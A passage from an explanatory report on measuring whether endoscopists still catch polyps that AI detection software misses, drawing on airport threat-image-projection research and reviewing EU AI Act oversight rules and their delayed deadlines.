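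The best evidence that such scores predict how well screeners detect real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in about 3% of bags. They compared the threat image projection (TIP) scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

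However, the scores overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, but by the later years they found over 90% of the fakes. They may have improved or come to recognise the images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 fakes. About a third had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a large weapon in a small purse. A screener who learns to look for flaws could score well on the fakes and still miss a real bomb.

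It is less certain that fake threats keep people vigilant. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) used TIP to track detection by 22 screeners during sessions of up to an hour. Detection held steady at low and average workloads but declined over time when bags came quickly. They also cite an earlier airport study in which detection at a high workload fell from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes. These results show that TIP can measure a lapse in vigilance, but not whether it prevents one, because every screener received fake threats.

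Laboratory experiments address that question more directly. In a surveillance task described in Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

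*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports an experiment closer to a clinical test. Volunteers searched artificial images, 4% of which contained a target. In one arrangement, two people checked each image. In the other, one person did, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the overall share with targets to 44%. The volunteers knew about the added images. With the added images, they found more targets but also made more false alarms, and their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without did not convincingly improve. Because the experiment compared this arrangement with double checking, it does not show that added targets are useless to someone who works alone. Chen and Howe also cite two studies of professionals, who read cervical smears or screened baggage, in which bursts of frequent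 targets did improve the ability to make this distinction.

Inserted targets therefore probably make people more willing to report something, but it is unclear whether they also make people better at seeing it. An endoscopist who is more willing to report stops to inspect more folds, which takes more time but could reveal lesions that the software left unmarked.

Copying the airport method into live colonoscopy would be difficult. A fake polyp would have to move convincingly with wet, folding tissue, and it could cover a real lesion. Inserting one would also alter the video the doctor steers by, which GI Genius leaves unchanged. The system would have to reveal each fake before anyone reached for a snare to remove it. Withholding a prompt leaves the video intact, and short video tests between patients avoid the risk to patients altogether.

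### What a hospital could monitor

Software can now do much of the record-keeping. Northwestern University's *Novel AI Tool Rapidly Measures Colonoscopy Quality* (2026) describes a program that reviewed recordings of nearly 18,600 colonoscopies by 55 physicians over 11 months. It measured withdrawal time, the number of polyps removed and how often physicians used a recommended removal technique. These measures don't show whether clinicians catch what the AI misses, but a hospital could link them to a log of the AI's boxes.

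The most useful figure would be the number of adenomas removed per 1,000 examinations that the AI had not boxed, with sessile serrated lesions counted separately. Barkun and colleagues also recommend tracking false alerts and how endoscopists use the software over time, since falling use may mean they have lost trust in it and heavy reliance may mean automation bias. A hospital could also measure the adenoma detection rate in sessions with the AI off and use a sample of recordings to check how often endoscopists dismiss a box around a real polyp.

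At Northwestern's volume, and with the rates assumed earlier, endoscopists who catch 70% of unmarked adenomas would remove about 89 of them every three months. The count would normally vary by chance between 70 and 107. If the catch rate fell to 55%, the expected count would be about 70, so an alarm set at the lower limit would go off in only about half of the quarters. Combining several quarters would make the alarm more sensitive, but a smaller hospital might need years of data to get a clear answer.

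Counts from live examinations are too small to judge individual clinicians fairly. The average Northwestern physician performed about 340 examinations in those 11 months and would have encountered eight or nine unmarked adenomas. Someone who caught six out of eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from 35% to 97%. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 fake threats per airport screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They advise a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, which took between 159 and 324 fake threats per screener. Only a video test could show an endoscopist that many unmarked adenomas.

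No study has established what catch rate is safe, so any trigger for action is a matter of judgement. It would be reasonable to act when the count of unmarked finds falls below its expected range, starting by checking for changes in the patients, the bowel preparation and the software version. An update that makes the software detect more will lower the count even if the endoscopists perform as well as before. Running the new version on old recordings would show how large a drop to expect.

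If those checks do not explain the fall, the endoscopists should take a video test with the software on and off. If they find clearly fewer unmarked polyps with it on, that would suggest they rely on it, and the hospital could respond with delayed boxes, more AI-off sessions or retraining. EU airports already go further, requiring screeners whose TIP score falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume work, as Riz à Porta and colleagues explain. If endoscopists do equally badly with the software off, the polyps are hard to see. Retraining people to trust the software less would not fix that, so the manufacturer should improve the detector or warn users about that type of lesion.

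### What reporting guidance and the law require

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline that Luo and colleagues cite, covers reporting on early clinical studies of AI that supports medical decisions. Researchers who follow it should describe how users interacted with the system, how often they agreed with its recommendations, why they departed from them, and what errors occurred. These details would reveal many wrong or dismissed boxes. The guideline is less suited to lesions the AI misses, because a lesion without a box produces no recommendation to agree or disagree with. A colonoscopy study could follow it without reporting how often clinicians catch those lesions.

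Device regulation has a similar gap, both in the FDA's rule for CADe and in the EU's Medical Device Regulation. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use and to monitor their products after sale. This gives them a reason to measure the catch rate but doesn't specifically require them to.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals most explicitly with human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, stop the system, and remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. An endoscopist can know about automation bias and still overlook an unmarked polyp. Evidence that oversight of a CADe system is effective ought therefore to include a catch rate, even if an off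 switch and a clear manual could seem to satisfy much of Article 14.

These duties do not yet apply to CADe. The EU postponed them through an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the embedded group, so the later date applies to detection software that counts as high-risk. Manufacturers and hospitals therefore have about 20 months from December 2026, long enough to run a video test and, in a large hospital network, to begin counting what endoscopists find without a box from the software.
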